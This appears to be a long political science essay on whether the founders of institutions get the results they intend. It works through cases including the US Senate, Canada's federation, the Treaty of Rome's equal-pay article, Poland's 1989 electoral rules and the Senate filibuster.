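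The Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 let voters in every state choose their senators. Pierson thinks it only ratified a change that had already happened, whereas Rossum thinks it was when the states lost their protection. The history of instructions favours Pierson, since legislatures had lost the power to direct senators half a century earlier. Rossum has a better case in states where legislators still had a real choice in 1913. The framers' main mistake concerned national parties. They had expected senators to depend on their states, but by the late nineteenth century senators depended largely on parties that also controlled elections to the state legislatures.

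### Canada's provinces

The American Civil War persuaded Canada's founders that they needed a strong central government. The US Constitution left to the states every power it did not give to the federal government, and John A. Macdonald, who became Canada's first prime minister, thought this had encouraged the southern states to see themselves as sovereign. He wanted Canada's central government to hold the unassigned powers instead. In December 1864 he told a colleague privately that anyone who lived to a normal age would see the central government absorb the provincial ones.

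The British North America Act of 1867 gave the federal parliament a general power to legislate for "peace, order, and good government", and the taxes that raised the most money. The federal cabinet could also strike down any provincial law within a year. The provinces took charge of hospitals, charities, schools, local government, and "property and civil rights". To pay for this, they received a yearly federal grant of 80 cents a head plus a small fixed sum. These powers mattered to French-speaking Quebec, which had insisted on controlling its own schools and civil law, but few people expected them to cost much.

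The growth of social policy later made the provinces' tasks expensive, as Ronald Watts emphasised in the 1987 article that Pierson cites. Canada's highest court of appeal at the time, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, also read "property and civil rights" broadly and the general federal power narrowly. In 1937 it struck down a federal unemployment insurance scheme, and the federal government had to obtain a constitutional amendment before it could set one up. The federal cabinet gradually stopped striking down provincial laws and last did so in 1943.

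The founders of Canada and the United States would probably be surprised by how their federations developed. Canada's provinces and municipalities now spend well over half of the country's public money. In the United States, power shifted toward the federal government, partly through broad readings of the commerce clause, and the federal government now spends more than half of public money.

Unlike the framers' opponents in the 1780s, Macdonald's critics did not foresee how strong the provinces would become. Antoine-Aimé Dorion, a leading opponent from Quebec, warned in 1865 that the plan would leave them almost powerless. He and Macdonald disagreed about whether that would be good, but they made much the same forecast, so Canada is a strong example of an effect that neither side foresaw.

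As Pierson predicts, the founders fixated on a recent failure. They worked hard on who should hold the unlisted powers and seem to have thought much less about which of the listed tasks might grow, although that would have been hard to predict anyway.

### Equal pay and the Treaty of Rome

When six European countries negotiated the Treaty of Rome, French law already required equal pay for men and women. French employers, particularly in textiles, feared competition from countries where women's wages were lower. France wanted the member states to align their social policies, Germany resisted, and Germany largely won. France received a concession in Article 119, which required member states to apply "the principle that men and women should receive equal pay for equal work".

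Most governments missed the treaty's deadline, the end of 1961, without serious consequences. Pierson describes the article as a way for France to save face and says it lay dormant for almost two decades. The signatories had little reason to expect anything else, since treaties normally bound governments and left it to other governments to complain.

The Court of Justice changed this in two rulings on other subjects. In 1963 it held that people could rely on some parts of the treaty in their national courts, and in 1964 it ruled that Community law prevails over national law. The Belgian lawyer Éliane Vogel-Polsky then looked for a worker who would bring a test case on Article 119. She found Gabrielle Defrenne, a stewardess with the airline Sabena, which had paid her less than male stewards for the same work and had made her leave at 40.

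In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the Court decided that workers could enforce equal pay in national courts, against private employers as well as the state. Because Britain and Ireland had warned about the cost of old claims, the Court let people claim for periods before the judgment only if they had already started proceedings.

By then governments had begun to advance the process themselves. Women's movements were growing, and politicians wanted an easy way to respond, so between 1975 and 1978 they agreed on directives (Community laws that member states must put into national law) about equal pay, equal treatment at work and social security. Catherine Hoskyns, whom Pierson quotes, later interviewed national officials and found that the negotiators "had no idea what force [the directives] would prove to have". The negotiators made much the same mistake as the founders of 1957, with less excuse,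 because the Court had already shown what it could do with a treaty.

In 1984 a committee of the Irish parliament credited the European Community with ending the rule that women had to leave certain jobs when they married, and with introducing maternity leave and protection against dismissal during pregnancy. The committee thought some of these changes might otherwise have taken decades. In *Barber* (1990) the European Court of Justice extended equal treatment to occupational pensions. Estimates of what backdated claims could cost in Britain ran as high as £40 billion, and the member states unanimously added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to limit such claims. In 2000 the Court ruled that the equal-pay article's economic purpose was secondary to its social one, reversing the French negotiators' priorities.

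Some of this would have happened anyway. Britain passed an Equal Pay Act in 1970, before it joined the Community, and the United States passed one in 1963. The article therefore caused only part of the change in women's rights at work, and its effect probably varied a good deal between countries.

### Did Europe's governments lose control?

Pierson used Article 119 in a dispute about who controls European integration. Intergovernmentalists hold that member states design European institutions to serve their own interests and stay in charge of them. In a 1996 article, Pierson accepted that governments dominate the big treaty negotiations. But he argued that they lose some control between negotiations because they think short-term, miss side effects and change their minds, and then find it too hard to go back. Undoing a treaty provision takes a unanimous vote, so one satisfied government can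 protect a result that all the others regret.

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik gave the fullest defence of the intergovernmental view in *The Choice for Europe*. He examined five major bargains between 1955 and 1991, relying where he could on cabinet minutes and other confidential records. He reasoned that if Pierson were right, these records should show unforeseen consequences and unexpected shifts in what governments wanted. He found that the unforeseen consequences were secondary and that governments' preferences changed slowly.

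Moravcsik's best evidence concerns farming. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, Moravcsik (2005) argues that the Community's founders knew that guaranteeing farmers high prices would produce huge food surpluses, which scholars have often described as unintended. Experts recommended lower support, but governments refused because it was politically unpalatable, especially in Germany. On this account, governments foresaw the surpluses and accepted them to win farmers' votes.

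He also points out that governments took much the same positions relative to one another for four decades. France wanted subsidised markets for its farm products, Germany wanted high prices and Britain opposed the whole policy. European legislation has not taken over national politics either. In 1988 Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, predicted that 80 per cent of economic law would come from the Community within ten years. Moravcsik puts the actual share of national rule-making at 10 to 20 per cent.

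The evidence on farming is strong, and it is a reason to hesitate before calling a bad result unintended. The governments' stable positions are weaker evidence, because a government can want the same thing for forty years and still be surprised by what a treaty does, just as Macdonald never stopped wanting a strong central government.

Moravcsik concedes that the Court of Justice acquired powers that governments had not intended it to have, but he thinks this required unusual conditions, including independent national courts with reasons to cooperate and many litigants with money at stake. He calls gender equality peripheral and complains that scholars keep returning to the same few examples. That is a fair objection to Pierson, who chose cases that illustrate his argument.

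But Moravcsik's choice of cases favours his side too. *A meeting ground for history and political science?* (2008) objects that, in his earlier work on the Single European Act of 1986, he tested the importance of governments by studying a conference of governments. If governments lose control between the big negotiations, as Pierson says, a study of those negotiations will mostly miss it. Moravcsik says he set out to explain the major bargains, not everything that happens in Europe, and calls his test of Pierson's claims preliminary.

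A better test would start with randomly chosen treaty articles. One team would read the negotiating papers and record what each government expected from each article. A second team, without seeing those forecasts, would measure what each article had done after 20 years. The researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, as the British Equal Pay Act shows. Moravcsik says a truly rigorous test would need detailed models of the domestic and international economy.

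Pierson's argument would be stronger if many of the large effects were missing from the papers, and if governments had tried and failed to reverse them. But he and Moravcsik might still disagree. Suppose 90 of 100 treaty articles worked as expected, but the other ten included those that gave the Court its power. Moravcsik could point to the 90, and Pierson could reply that the ten mattered more. They would need to agree beforehand on how to weigh an article's importance, perhaps by the money involved or the number of national laws it changed.

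Later events have not settled the matter. Around 2004, a critic of Moravcsik suggested in a reply available from the Institut Delors (2018) that monetary union and the admission of eastern European countries, both of which governments had chosen, could have far-reaching indirect consequences. The euro area debt crisis from 2010 made the warning about monetary union look prescient. In *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, Moravcsik (2018) still maintained that his theory explains most of the major steps up to 1992, but he excluded the euro from his generally favourable judgement of the EU.

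On present evidence, European governments mostly got the large economic bargains they wanted, but had much less control over what courts and expert committees did with the details. Founders seem to predict best when they care a great deal about an effect and it follows directly from the rule, as farm surpluses follow from high prices. Article 119, by contrast, was a minor concession whose effect depended on litigants and judges.

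### Causes and consequences

Each of the three histories has more than one cause, and their founders had different chances of avoiding the mistake.

| Case | Main causes | Who foresaw the result? |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | National parties changed the surroundings; long terms interacted with rapid turnover in the legislatures | Opponents foresaw independent senators, and supporters partly accepted this |
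| Canadian federation | Government grew; the founders concentrated on the American Civil War | Apparently nobody |
| Article 119 | The article interacted with new legal doctrines; negotiators paid little attention to the later directives | Apparently nobody among the negotiators |

Many people prefer these results to what the founders intended. Few Americans want state legislatures to choose their senators again. Working women in Ireland gained from a clause that French negotiators had wanted in order to protect French industry. In Canada, Saskatchewan used its powers over health to introduce public hospital insurance in 1947 and insurance for doctors' bills in 1962. Other provinces copied both with the help of federal money, and by 1972 every province had them. Macdonald's plan for a dominant central government might have produced the same system, but a single poor province would have had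 less room to try it first.

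## How often do founders get the results they wanted?

The US Senate, Canada's constitution and Article 119 are famous partly because they turned out differently from what their founders expected. Scholars have less reason to write about a clause that worked as planned. If 100 out of 1,000 institutions disappoint their founders, and historians write about one in five of these but only one in a hundred of the others, the literature will contain 20 failures and 9 successes. A reader might conclude that founders fail more than two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

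Many rules are also bargains between people with different aims, so it is often unclear what "the founders" wanted. *The Tailor of Marrakech* (Taagepera and Kaminski, 2025) describes how this happened with Estonia's electoral law of 1992. The Christian Democrats wanted a version of the German system, the Popular Front wanted to keep the existing rules with small changes, and former communist managers wanted to put off the election because they expected to lose it. After two years of bargaining they produced a law that combined Finnish, Israeli and German elements. Voters had to choose an individual candidate, but most of the seats then went to people on national lists whose order the parties had fixed. None of the three groups had set out to get this system, so it is hard to say whether the founders failed or compromised.

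A single party can be divided too. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held a majority on its own for almost four decades, and its leaders proposed new electoral rules in 1956, 1973 and 1991. A 1973 projection suggested that the party's share of lower-house seats would rise from 55 to 79 per cent. McElwain, in *Manipulating Electoral Rules*, blames the failure of all three plans on the party's junior members, who had built personal followings in their districts and feared losing their seats if the boundaries moved. A study limited to the reforms that parliaments adopted would miss failed proposals like these.

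### What a fair test needs

A fair test of any institution would resemble the one suggested for treaty articles. It would need a recorded aim, a measurable effect, a sample chosen without regard to outcomes, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The estimate is needed because a party that loses seats after a reform may have lost even more without it.

The choice of electoral rules comes closest to meeting these conditions. Parties want seats, which are easy to count, and political scientists have a fairly good idea of which rules help whom. Large parties tend to prefer restrictive rules, such as majority voting, while small ones prefer inclusive rules, such as proportional representation, which gives each party roughly the same share of seats as of votes. Josep Colomer builds on this pattern in *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*. Researchers can also use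 the votes from an election to work out how many seats each party would have won under another rule, although some people might have voted differently under that rule.

Parties sometimes have aims other than winning seats. Nina Barzachka has argued that powerful ruling parties may accept a loss of seats to keep the regime stable. Seat counts also measure effects at the next election, whereas Pierson's argument is mostly about effects decades later. If founders often misjudge the next election, they will probably do worse over 30 years, but even those who predict it correctly may be wrong about later effects.

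### Poland in 1989

In 1988 Poland's communist party, the PZPR, faced a failing economy and two waves of strikes. It agreed to talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had banned, and the two sides met at the "Round Table" from February to April 1989. Hayden's *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* draws on interviews with the main participants and records of the Politburo, the party's top committee, so the party's aims are unusually well documented. Most of its leaders wanted to share responsibility for economic reform without giving up power. An internal paper of September 1988 proposed a strong president who would always be a party member.

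The two sides agreed to reserve 65 per cent of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for the communists and their allies. The communists got 38 per cent, and most of the rest went to two satellite parties that had always voted with them. Independents could compete for the other 161 seats. All 100 seats in a new Senate were open to anyone. The communists wanted a majority rule for the contested seats, with a second round if nobody won more than half the votes in the first, and Solidarity accepted.

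The communist negotiators worried much more about the majority the Sejm would need to override the Senate than about how votes would turn into seats. Solidarity wanted two-thirds, and the communists offered three-fifths. Two-thirds was eight seats more than the deal guaranteed to the communists and their allies, and the Politburo heard a long report on this danger. By contrast, a detailed memo to regional party secretaries in February did not mention how votes would turn into seats.

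In June Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Neither side had expected such a lopsided result, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. The communist candidate for prime minister could not form a government. Within three months both satellite parties had changed sides, and Poland had a Solidarity prime minister.

Solidarity had won about 70 per cent of the votes and the communist side about 25 per cent, but under the majority rules the communist side won no seats. Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, worked out what would have happened under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates in districts with several seats and the results are roughly proportional. Kaminski concluded that both sides would have accepted this system. The communists had rejected party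 lists because they did not want to register rival parties and hoped to run popular television personalities, but the single transferable vote needs no lists.

By this calculation the old regime's parties would have won between 32 and 46 of the open seats, giving them about 72 to 75 per cent of the Sejm. This could have changed who governed. The two main satellite parties had 103 seats, so when they joined Solidarity's 161 the new coalition had 264, well above the 231 needed for a majority. Under the single transferable vote Solidarity would have had between 115 and 129 seats, and the same coalition between 218 and 232, which might not have been a majority. The satellites might also have been less willing to desert the ruling party if it had not been humiliated in the election.

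The communists overestimated their support, and this kept them from seeing that they had also chosen the wrong electoral rule. With the support they expected, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the Politburo, recalled that the leaders counted on 50 to 60 per cent of the vote and about 64 seats in the Senate. Their real support would have earned them about 30 seats under proportional rules.

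| Senate rule | Communist seats at the support their leaders expected | Communist seats at their actual support |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | about 64 | 0 |
| Proportional | about 55 | about 30 |

Under majority rules, the party would win nine more seats if its leaders were right about their popularity and 30 fewer if they were wrong. Those rules were the better bet on average only if the leaders were more than 77 per cent sure of being right (30 ÷ 39).

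The party's leaders had little reason to be so sure. In a January 1989 poll, only 26 per cent of respondents thought the party served society well, and about 30 per cent of people approached for such polls refused to answer, many of them probably Solidarity supporters. Prime Minister Mieczysław Rakowski recalled a May poll that put the government side at 14 per cent and Solidarity at 40. The leaders assumed that everyone else would vote for them. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, told Hayden, "We were used to winning the election no matter what!"

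Experts had also warned the communists. Stanisław Gebethner, a legal scholar on the government side, proposed electing the Senate proportionally from 13 large districts. A Politburo member replied that the provincial secretaries expected to win under majority rules and that the party would trust their instincts. Werblan made a similar proposal in a letter to Rakowski on 17 March, and Jerzy Wiatr, another adviser, suggested giving each voter a single vote, so that the party might win the second seat in many provinces. Most of the interviews took place ten years later, when people may have claimed more foresight than they had, but Werblan's letter dates from before the election, so the party could have known that majority rules might hurt it.

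Even so, "the communists" did not all want the same thing. Lech Kaczyński, a Solidarity negotiator and later president, divided them into people who had opposed the talks, people who believed in a reformed system, and younger people who wanted a way into the next one. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, who surprised colleagues by proposing free elections to the Senate, became president of democratic Poland in 1995. That outcome does not show that he had planned it, and Pierson criticised the habit of inferring aims from outcomes.

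### Information and mistakes

Poland's new parties learned about electoral rules quickly, but at first this did not help them much. For the reforms of 1989, 1991 and 1993, Taagepera and Kaminski report that a party's decision to support or oppose a change matched its interest in a larger share of seats only about half the time, no better than chance. After the 1991 rules had let many small parties into the Sejm, the deputies passed a stricter law in 1993. Right-wing parties, many of them with roots in Solidarity, then won 32 per cent of the votes but 8 per cent of the seats, and the communists' successors returned to government. The parties were choosing rules while opinion polls were biased, voters changed their minds quickly, and new parties kept appearing. Their choices improved later, as their experts gained experience and the party system settled down.

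If poor information causes such mistakes, better-informed politicians should make fewer of them when voting on the same reform. Figueroa (2015), in *The Capital Mistake*, tested this on Argentina, where a single party had ruled since 1880. In November 1911 the lower house voted to give the runner-up a third of each district's seats, which had previously all gone to the winning list. The ruling party collapsed soon after the reform took effect. Figueroa counted a legislator's vote as correct if they supported the reform and won their next election, or opposed it and lost. The analysis covered 77 votes, or 94 with abstentions counted as support.

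Local bosses knew the most about how an election would go, but before good telephones and aeroplanes, a legislator in Buenos Aires could not easily consult bosses in a distant province. Legislators from farther away made worse choices. Among those who attended every debate, doubling the distance lowered the chance of a correct vote by five or six percentage points. Missing debates seemed to help legislators from remote districts, who may have used the time to go home and ask the bosses. The effect of distance shrank when Figueroa accounted for other differences between legislators, and in one version of the analysis it could have been due to chance.

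The scoring is also rough, because a legislator who supported the reform and lost might have lost under the old rules too. Figueroa acknowledges that nobody can observe how each candidate would have done under both sets of rules.

Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman's *Strategic Fools* (2005) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It covers western Europe in the early twentieth century, when many countries extended the vote, and eastern Europe after communism. They argued that politicians tried to choose electoral rules that would help them but often failed because they faced so much uncertainty. Their evidence was the seats that ruling parties lost after the rules changed. These losses are good evidence that the parties were disappointed but weaker evidence that they chose badly, because a party in decline can lose seats under any rule.

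Shvetsova (2003), in *Endogenous Selection of Institutions and Their Exogenous Effects*, found that the designers of post-communist election laws had incomplete information and often could not predict the results. This finding helps researchers who study how electoral rules affect parties. Parties may choose a rule to suit themselves, which makes its effects hard to isolate. If the designers could not foresee those effects, the problem largely goes away, and researchers can treat the rule almost as if it had come from outside.

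Kinsey and Shvetsova (2008), in *Applying the methodology of mechanism design to the choice of electoral systems*, compared the post-communist reforms with older ones from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They used a game-theory model to predict which rules each party should have preferred if it only wanted electoral success, and found that some actual choices did not match. The fit differed systematically between the two periods and also varied within the older one. They linked both differences to how good the designers' information was.

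This supports the idea that information matters, but the comparison between the periods is not exact. Information after communism was so poor that Kinsey and Shvetsova could not reliably apply the model and had to rely on qualitative judgement. They also asked whether a rule made sense as an attempt to win seats, not whether the attempt succeeded.

### Shrewd parties and cautious ones

*Setting the Rules of the Game* (Boix 1999) provides the best evidence that parties can choose electoral rules well. Before countries gave all men the vote, they generally elected legislators under majority or plurality rules. Suppose Liberals and Conservatives each have half the votes in every district. The electorate then doubles, and all the new voters support the Socialists, who now have 50 per cent of the vote to each old party's 25. The Socialists would win every seat under plurality rules, whereas each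 old party would win a quarter of the seats under proportional representation.

The old parties should therefore switch to proportional representation. Their combined share of seats will fall from 100 per cent to 50, and a researcher who counts lost seats as mistakes would count the switch as one, even though it saved them from losing everything. If one of the old parties is much stronger than the other, it should keep the old rules, because it can expect anti-socialist voters to unite behind it. Boix thinks this is roughly why Britain's Conservatives did not want proportional representation after the First World War.

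To test the theory, Boix compared 22 countries that were democracies between the world wars. He tried to explain each country's "effective threshold", roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of winning a seat. His main explanatory variable was "threat", the socialist vote multiplied by a measure of how divided the other parties were. Threat and the size of the country together accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in thresholds. The model predicts a threshold of about 31.5 per cent for a country with no socialist party, and about 22 per cent for one with a 20 per cent socialist vote and four other parties. Adding nine later democracies produced similar results.

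Old parties facing a strong socialist movement therefore tended to pick the rules that would protect them, which makes it hard to believe that founders generally fail to anticipate the next election. But Boix inferred the parties' aims from their circumstances and did not check afterwards whether each party got the seats it expected. For countries that introduced proportional representation together with universal male suffrage, such as Luxembourg and the Netherlands, Boix also measured the socialist threat from elections held under the new rules, whose results the founders could not have known. Using earlier elections instead did not change the findings, so this is probably not a serious flaw.

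Andrews and Jackman reworked Boix's analysis and concluded that uncertainty had limited strategic choice even in these countries. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Boix limits the argument to places where governments could predict future competition with some certainty, and expects politicians elsewhere to choose rules mostly to reduce their risks.

Timothy Frye found this kind of caution in a 1997 study of how about two dozen post-communist countries designed their presidencies. Where one candidate was the clear favourite and had enough bargaining power, the country tended to get a strong presidency. Where nobody knew who would win, politicians kept the office weak to limit what they would lose if a rival won it. Poland's communists instead wanted a strong presidency, with Jaruzelski in mind, and he won the office in parliament by a single vote. At the end of 1990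 its powers passed to Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader.

Electoral rules show much the same pattern. Bielasiak (2006), in *Regime Diversity and Electoral Systems in Post-Communism*, classified the first elections of all 28 post-communist states. All six democratic regimes used proportional representation, either alone or mixed with single-member districts. Four of the six authoritarian regimes used majority rules alone, and the other two used mixed systems. The 16 regimes in between were almost evenly split among majority, mixed and proportional systems. Bielasiak argues that this is because dominant rulers want rules that reward the strongest party, while people unsure of their strength want insurance against losing.

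The sample is complete, which is an advantage, but its contents still depend on definitions. It lists Poland as a democracy with proportional representation, which fits the country's first fully free election, in 1991. The table therefore leaves out the communists' mistake of 1989.

Hedging also affects how often founders seem to succeed. A party that chooses proportional representation as insurance expects a modest result and will usually get one. A party that gambles on winning everything will be disappointed more often, even if it is just as well informed. A low rate of disappointment may therefore reflect modest aims rather than good foresight.

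### How long constitutions last

Parties care about more than seats, and most institutions are not electoral rules. A broader measure is how long an institution survives. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789 and found that a typical one lasted only about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped write them and if they were detailed and fairly easy to amend.

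This is a large sample, and nobody picked the cases for their outcomes. It would show that most founders failed if they had all wanted permanent constitutions. But an early end is a poor measure of failure, because constitutions end for many reasons that have little to do with whether they worked as planned. Poland's constitution of May 1791 lasted less than two years because Russia invaded. South Africa's negotiators meant the interim constitution of 1993 to be temporary, and they planned for its replacement a few years later. A president may also replace a constitution because its term limit is working as its founders hoped.

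A constitution's long life can be just as misleading about whether its founders got what they wanted. The founders of West Germany called their 1949 constitution a "Basic Law" because they meant it to last only until the country reunited, but it is still in force more than 35 years after reunification. Canada's 1867 constitution also survives, but without the dominant central government that Macdonald wanted. The features that help constitutions last make this problem worse, since a constitution that is easy to amend can survive while later politicians change much of what it does.

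Researchers would need to know what each set of founders wanted the constitution to do, and for how long, before they could use its lifespan to measure success. Some founders mainly want to end a civil war or get through the next election. A constitution that keeps the peace for ten years and then collapses may have given them most of what they wanted.

### No general failure rate

Nobody knows how often founders fail to get what they wanted, because no study has drawn a random sample of institutions, recorded what their founders wanted and checked the results decades later. The closest these studies come to a rate is the Polish figure of about half, which covers three reforms in one country during a revolution. In the countries Boix studied, the parties were more settled and the choices fitted their interests much better.

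The evidence supports the narrower claim that founders are more likely to get the results they want when they have good information about their own support and when the same parties will still be competing after the rules change. They do worse when the parties, the voters and the rules are all new, as in Poland. Good information also helps only if it reaches the people who decide and they believe it, and Jaruzelski's colleagues did not believe it. Pierson's claim that founders often misjudge the effects of their choices is therefore well supported for periods of upheaval. The stronger claim, that founders rarely get what they intended, may be true of effects that take decades to appear, but researchers have not yet counted enough cases to know.

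## Are founders' mistakes corrected later?

Founders could be wrong about everything and still leave good institutions behind if the bad ones disappeared or improved. Many economists think business works like this. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that competition can produce efficient firms even if their managers choose blindly. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving would be on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned well.

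Suppose 10 firms out of 100 have a good structure, and 5 per cent of these firms close each year, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. After 20 years, about four of the good firms and one of the others will still exist. The share of good firms will have risen from 10 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, even though no firm has changed its structure.

Oliver Williamson put more weight on learning. A firm that pays its sales staff a bonus for each order may discover that they are signing up customers who never pay. The managers can then correct the mistake by changing the bonus, without a rival having to drive the firm out of business.

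### Competition and learning in politics

Pierson answers this argument most fully in a companion article, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, which limits how bad bosses can be. But an electoral law has no rival in its own territory, so a citizen who dislikes it can escape it only by emigrating. Even rivalry between states may do little to improve the law, because a state with a strong economy can keep a bad one indefinitely.

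Learning is also harder in politics than in business. A shop that changes its opening hours can see the effect on sales within weeks. Suppose a country changes its electoral law to get more stable governments, and holds three elections in the next 12 years. Governments last longer, but turnout falls and a regional party loses its seats. Analysts have only three elections to study, and a recession and a change of party leaders may have affected all of them. Even if they could isolate the effect of the law, citizens would disagree about whether stability was worth the loss, with no market price to settle the question.

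The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a more general objection to the idea that societies get stuck with bad choices. They argued in 1995 that a bad choice matters only if people could have known of a better one at the time, since otherwise nobody made an avoidable error. They added that if people can identify a better option, investors will fund it early in order to profit later. Pierson accepts much of this for a firm choosing a technology, but points out that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. He also thinks unavoidable errors are worth studying because they help explain why a country has the institutions it has. Functional explanations should be judged by whether they get those causes right, even when nobody could have avoided the error.

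### Why a known mistake can survive

Even when people recognise a mistake, veto points may prevent them from correcting it. More fundamental rules tend to have more veto points. In the United States, an ordinary law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president. A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block it. A veto protects a mistake when its holder benefits from the mistake or demands large concessions for agreeing to correct it.

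Founders often add such obstacles on purpose because of what Terry Moe calls political uncertainty. An agency that is easy to steer helps a group while the group's allies govern, but can harm it once its opponents take over. Suppose a flexible agency gives the group 10 units of benefit a year under its allies and does it 10 units of harm a year under its opponents. A rigid agency, with duties and deadlines fixed in law, gives the group 4 units of benefit a year whoever governs. The group should prefer the rigid agency unless it expects its allies to govern more than 70 per cent of the time. Moe wrote that founders in this position "purposely create structures that even they cannot control".

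These founders know that they are giving up the power to fix mistakes later. Their choice may be sensible, but the law protects their mistakes as well as what they got right. Pierson adds that interest groups probably fear successors more than politicians do, because politicians may not care what happens to an agency after they leave office. Founders who want to make a credible commitment also make their rules hard to change, which protects their mistakes too.

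Rules also become harder to replace as people adapt to them. Pierson draws on the economists Brian Arthur and Douglass North to list four sources of increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next more attractive. Institutions are expensive to set up, so people would rather keep one than replace it. People get better at working within rules they know. A rule becomes more useful to each person as others follow it and organise their own affairs around it. Finally, people support the arrangement they expect to last, which helps it last.

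Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. At the start, every final mixture is equally likely. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A small event at a founding can therefore matter more than a larger one decades later. Unlike the colours in the urn, however, one rule can be better than another, and reformers can sometimes tell which.

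They may still not switch. Suppose a better rule would bring 5 extra units in every later year. Switching in the first year would lose 20 units, and this loss grows by 10 per cent with each year of delay as people adapt to the old rule. Under the weights used earlier for founders' horizons, a politician who is certain to stay in office values the gain at 95 units, so switching remains worthwhile for about 16 years. A politician with a 75 per cent yearly chance of staying values the same gain at about 12 units, which is less than the initial loss, and would never switch.

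The evidence that politics often works like this is mostly indirect. Pierson cites research by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had each enrolled a large share of the population at some point. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above Skocpol's size threshold for at least five decades. But an association may also last because it is well run and its members like it. To show that people are stuck with an institution, a researcher has to find a better alternative that they would have chosen if switching had been easy.

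### The Senate filibuster

A filibuster uses up a legislature's time to prevent a decision. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes out of 100, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports. The political scientist Sarah Binder argued in *The history of the filibuster*, her 2010 testimony to a Senate committee, that senators created the filibuster by mistake. Americans often assume that the framers of the Constitution planned it.

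The House and the Senate began in 1789 with nearly identical rulebooks. Both included a motion called the "previous question", which a simple majority of the House now uses to end debate. In 1805 the outgoing vice-president, Aaron Burr, advised the Senate to tidy its rules and said it could do without this motion. *The Previous Question* (Bomboy, 2022) quotes John Quincy Adams, then a senator, who recorded Burr's reason that a motion to postpone a matter indefinitely served the purpose much better. The Senate dropped the previous question in 1806.

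Little happened for three decades, and Binder dates the first real filibuster to 1837. By the 1840s Senate leaders wanted a way to end debate, but their opponents could filibuster any proposal to create one. The leaders usually gave up because a long fight over the rules would have taken time away from their bills.

In March 1917, eighty years after the first filibuster, the Senate adopted a limited remedy, a rule that let two-thirds of the senators voting end debate. A group of senators had blocked President Woodrow Wilson's plan to arm merchant ships against German attack. Wilson denounced the group, newspapers called reform a war measure, and crowds burned senators in effigy. Five of the six Democrats on the committee that negotiated the rule wanted a simple majority to be able to end debate. They settled for two-thirds, and in return the opponents promised not to obstruct the change.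 The Senate approved it by 76 votes to 3.

The new rule, cloture, achieved little at first. By the summer of 1962 the Senate had used it successfully only four times, most recently in 1927, according to *Turning point*, an account of that year's debate on communications satellites. Wawro's 2010 testimony, *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975*, describes how obstruction went from a rare and slightly disreputable tactic to an established part of Senate life over these decades.

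Several scholars doubt that the Senate's decision to drop the motion in 1806 mattered much. Joseph Cooper found in 1962 that senators had used it to postpone matters, not to force a vote. Richard Beeman agreed in 1968 that this was its purpose, although he found four occasions before 1806 when the Senate used it to force a vote, with limited success. In 1997 the legal scholars Catherine Fisk and Erwin Chemerinsky thought the record too unclear to settle what the motion did. The political scientist Gregory Koger adds that the House kept its motion and still had more filibustering than the Senate for most of the nineteenth century.

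Binder replied to Koger in Washington Monthly's *Back to 1806* (2012). She accepted that the Senate had not used the motion to let a majority end debate, and said this was why she called the filibuster an accident. Senators in 1806 could not have known that the House would later turn the same motion into a powerful tool. Around 1890, Speaker Thomas Reed used it to force a vote on rules that largely ended obstruction in the House, which the motion alone had not done. Senators who wanted similar rules had no such motion.

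Binder's reply is convincing about the origin of the filibuster. Nobody in 1806 seems to have intended or expected it, and the historians' evidence helps explain why the senators were unconcerned. It is less certain that the Senate would have followed the House if it had kept the motion.

Koger's other argument is about the filibuster's survival. According to a post on the political science site Good Authority, a simple majority of senators has always been able to restrict filibusters if it was willing to take extreme measures. One method begins with a ruling from the presiding officer that a majority may end debate. Opponents can appeal the ruling and try to filibuster the appeal. The majority then moves to set the appeal aside, and senators have to vote on that motion without debate. The Congressional Research Service's *“Entrenchment” of Senate Procedure and the “Nuclear Option” for Change*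 explains that setting the appeal aside confirms the ruling, although the presiding officer is supposed to follow precedent and leave constitutional questions to the full Senate.

Majorities long hesitated to do anything like this. In 1959 the Senate even added a clause that its rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules prescribe. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes how this clause and the filibuster defeated repeated reform attempts. In 1975 the Senate lowered the requirement for most business to three-fifths of all senators but kept two-thirds of those voting for changes to the rules. But Shepsle stresses that a body that governs itself can break its own rules whenever enough members agree. Democrats used a simple majority to remove the 60-vote requirement for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for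 Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

These two votes support Koger's view of what a determined majority can do and weaken the idea that senators have been trapped since 1806. Even in 1917, by Binder's count, "at least 40" of the 96 senators supported ending debate by simple majority. A majority may never have wanted to abolish the filibuster. But the missing motion still mattered, because a Senate majority had to break with precedent to do what a House majority could do under its ordinary rules.

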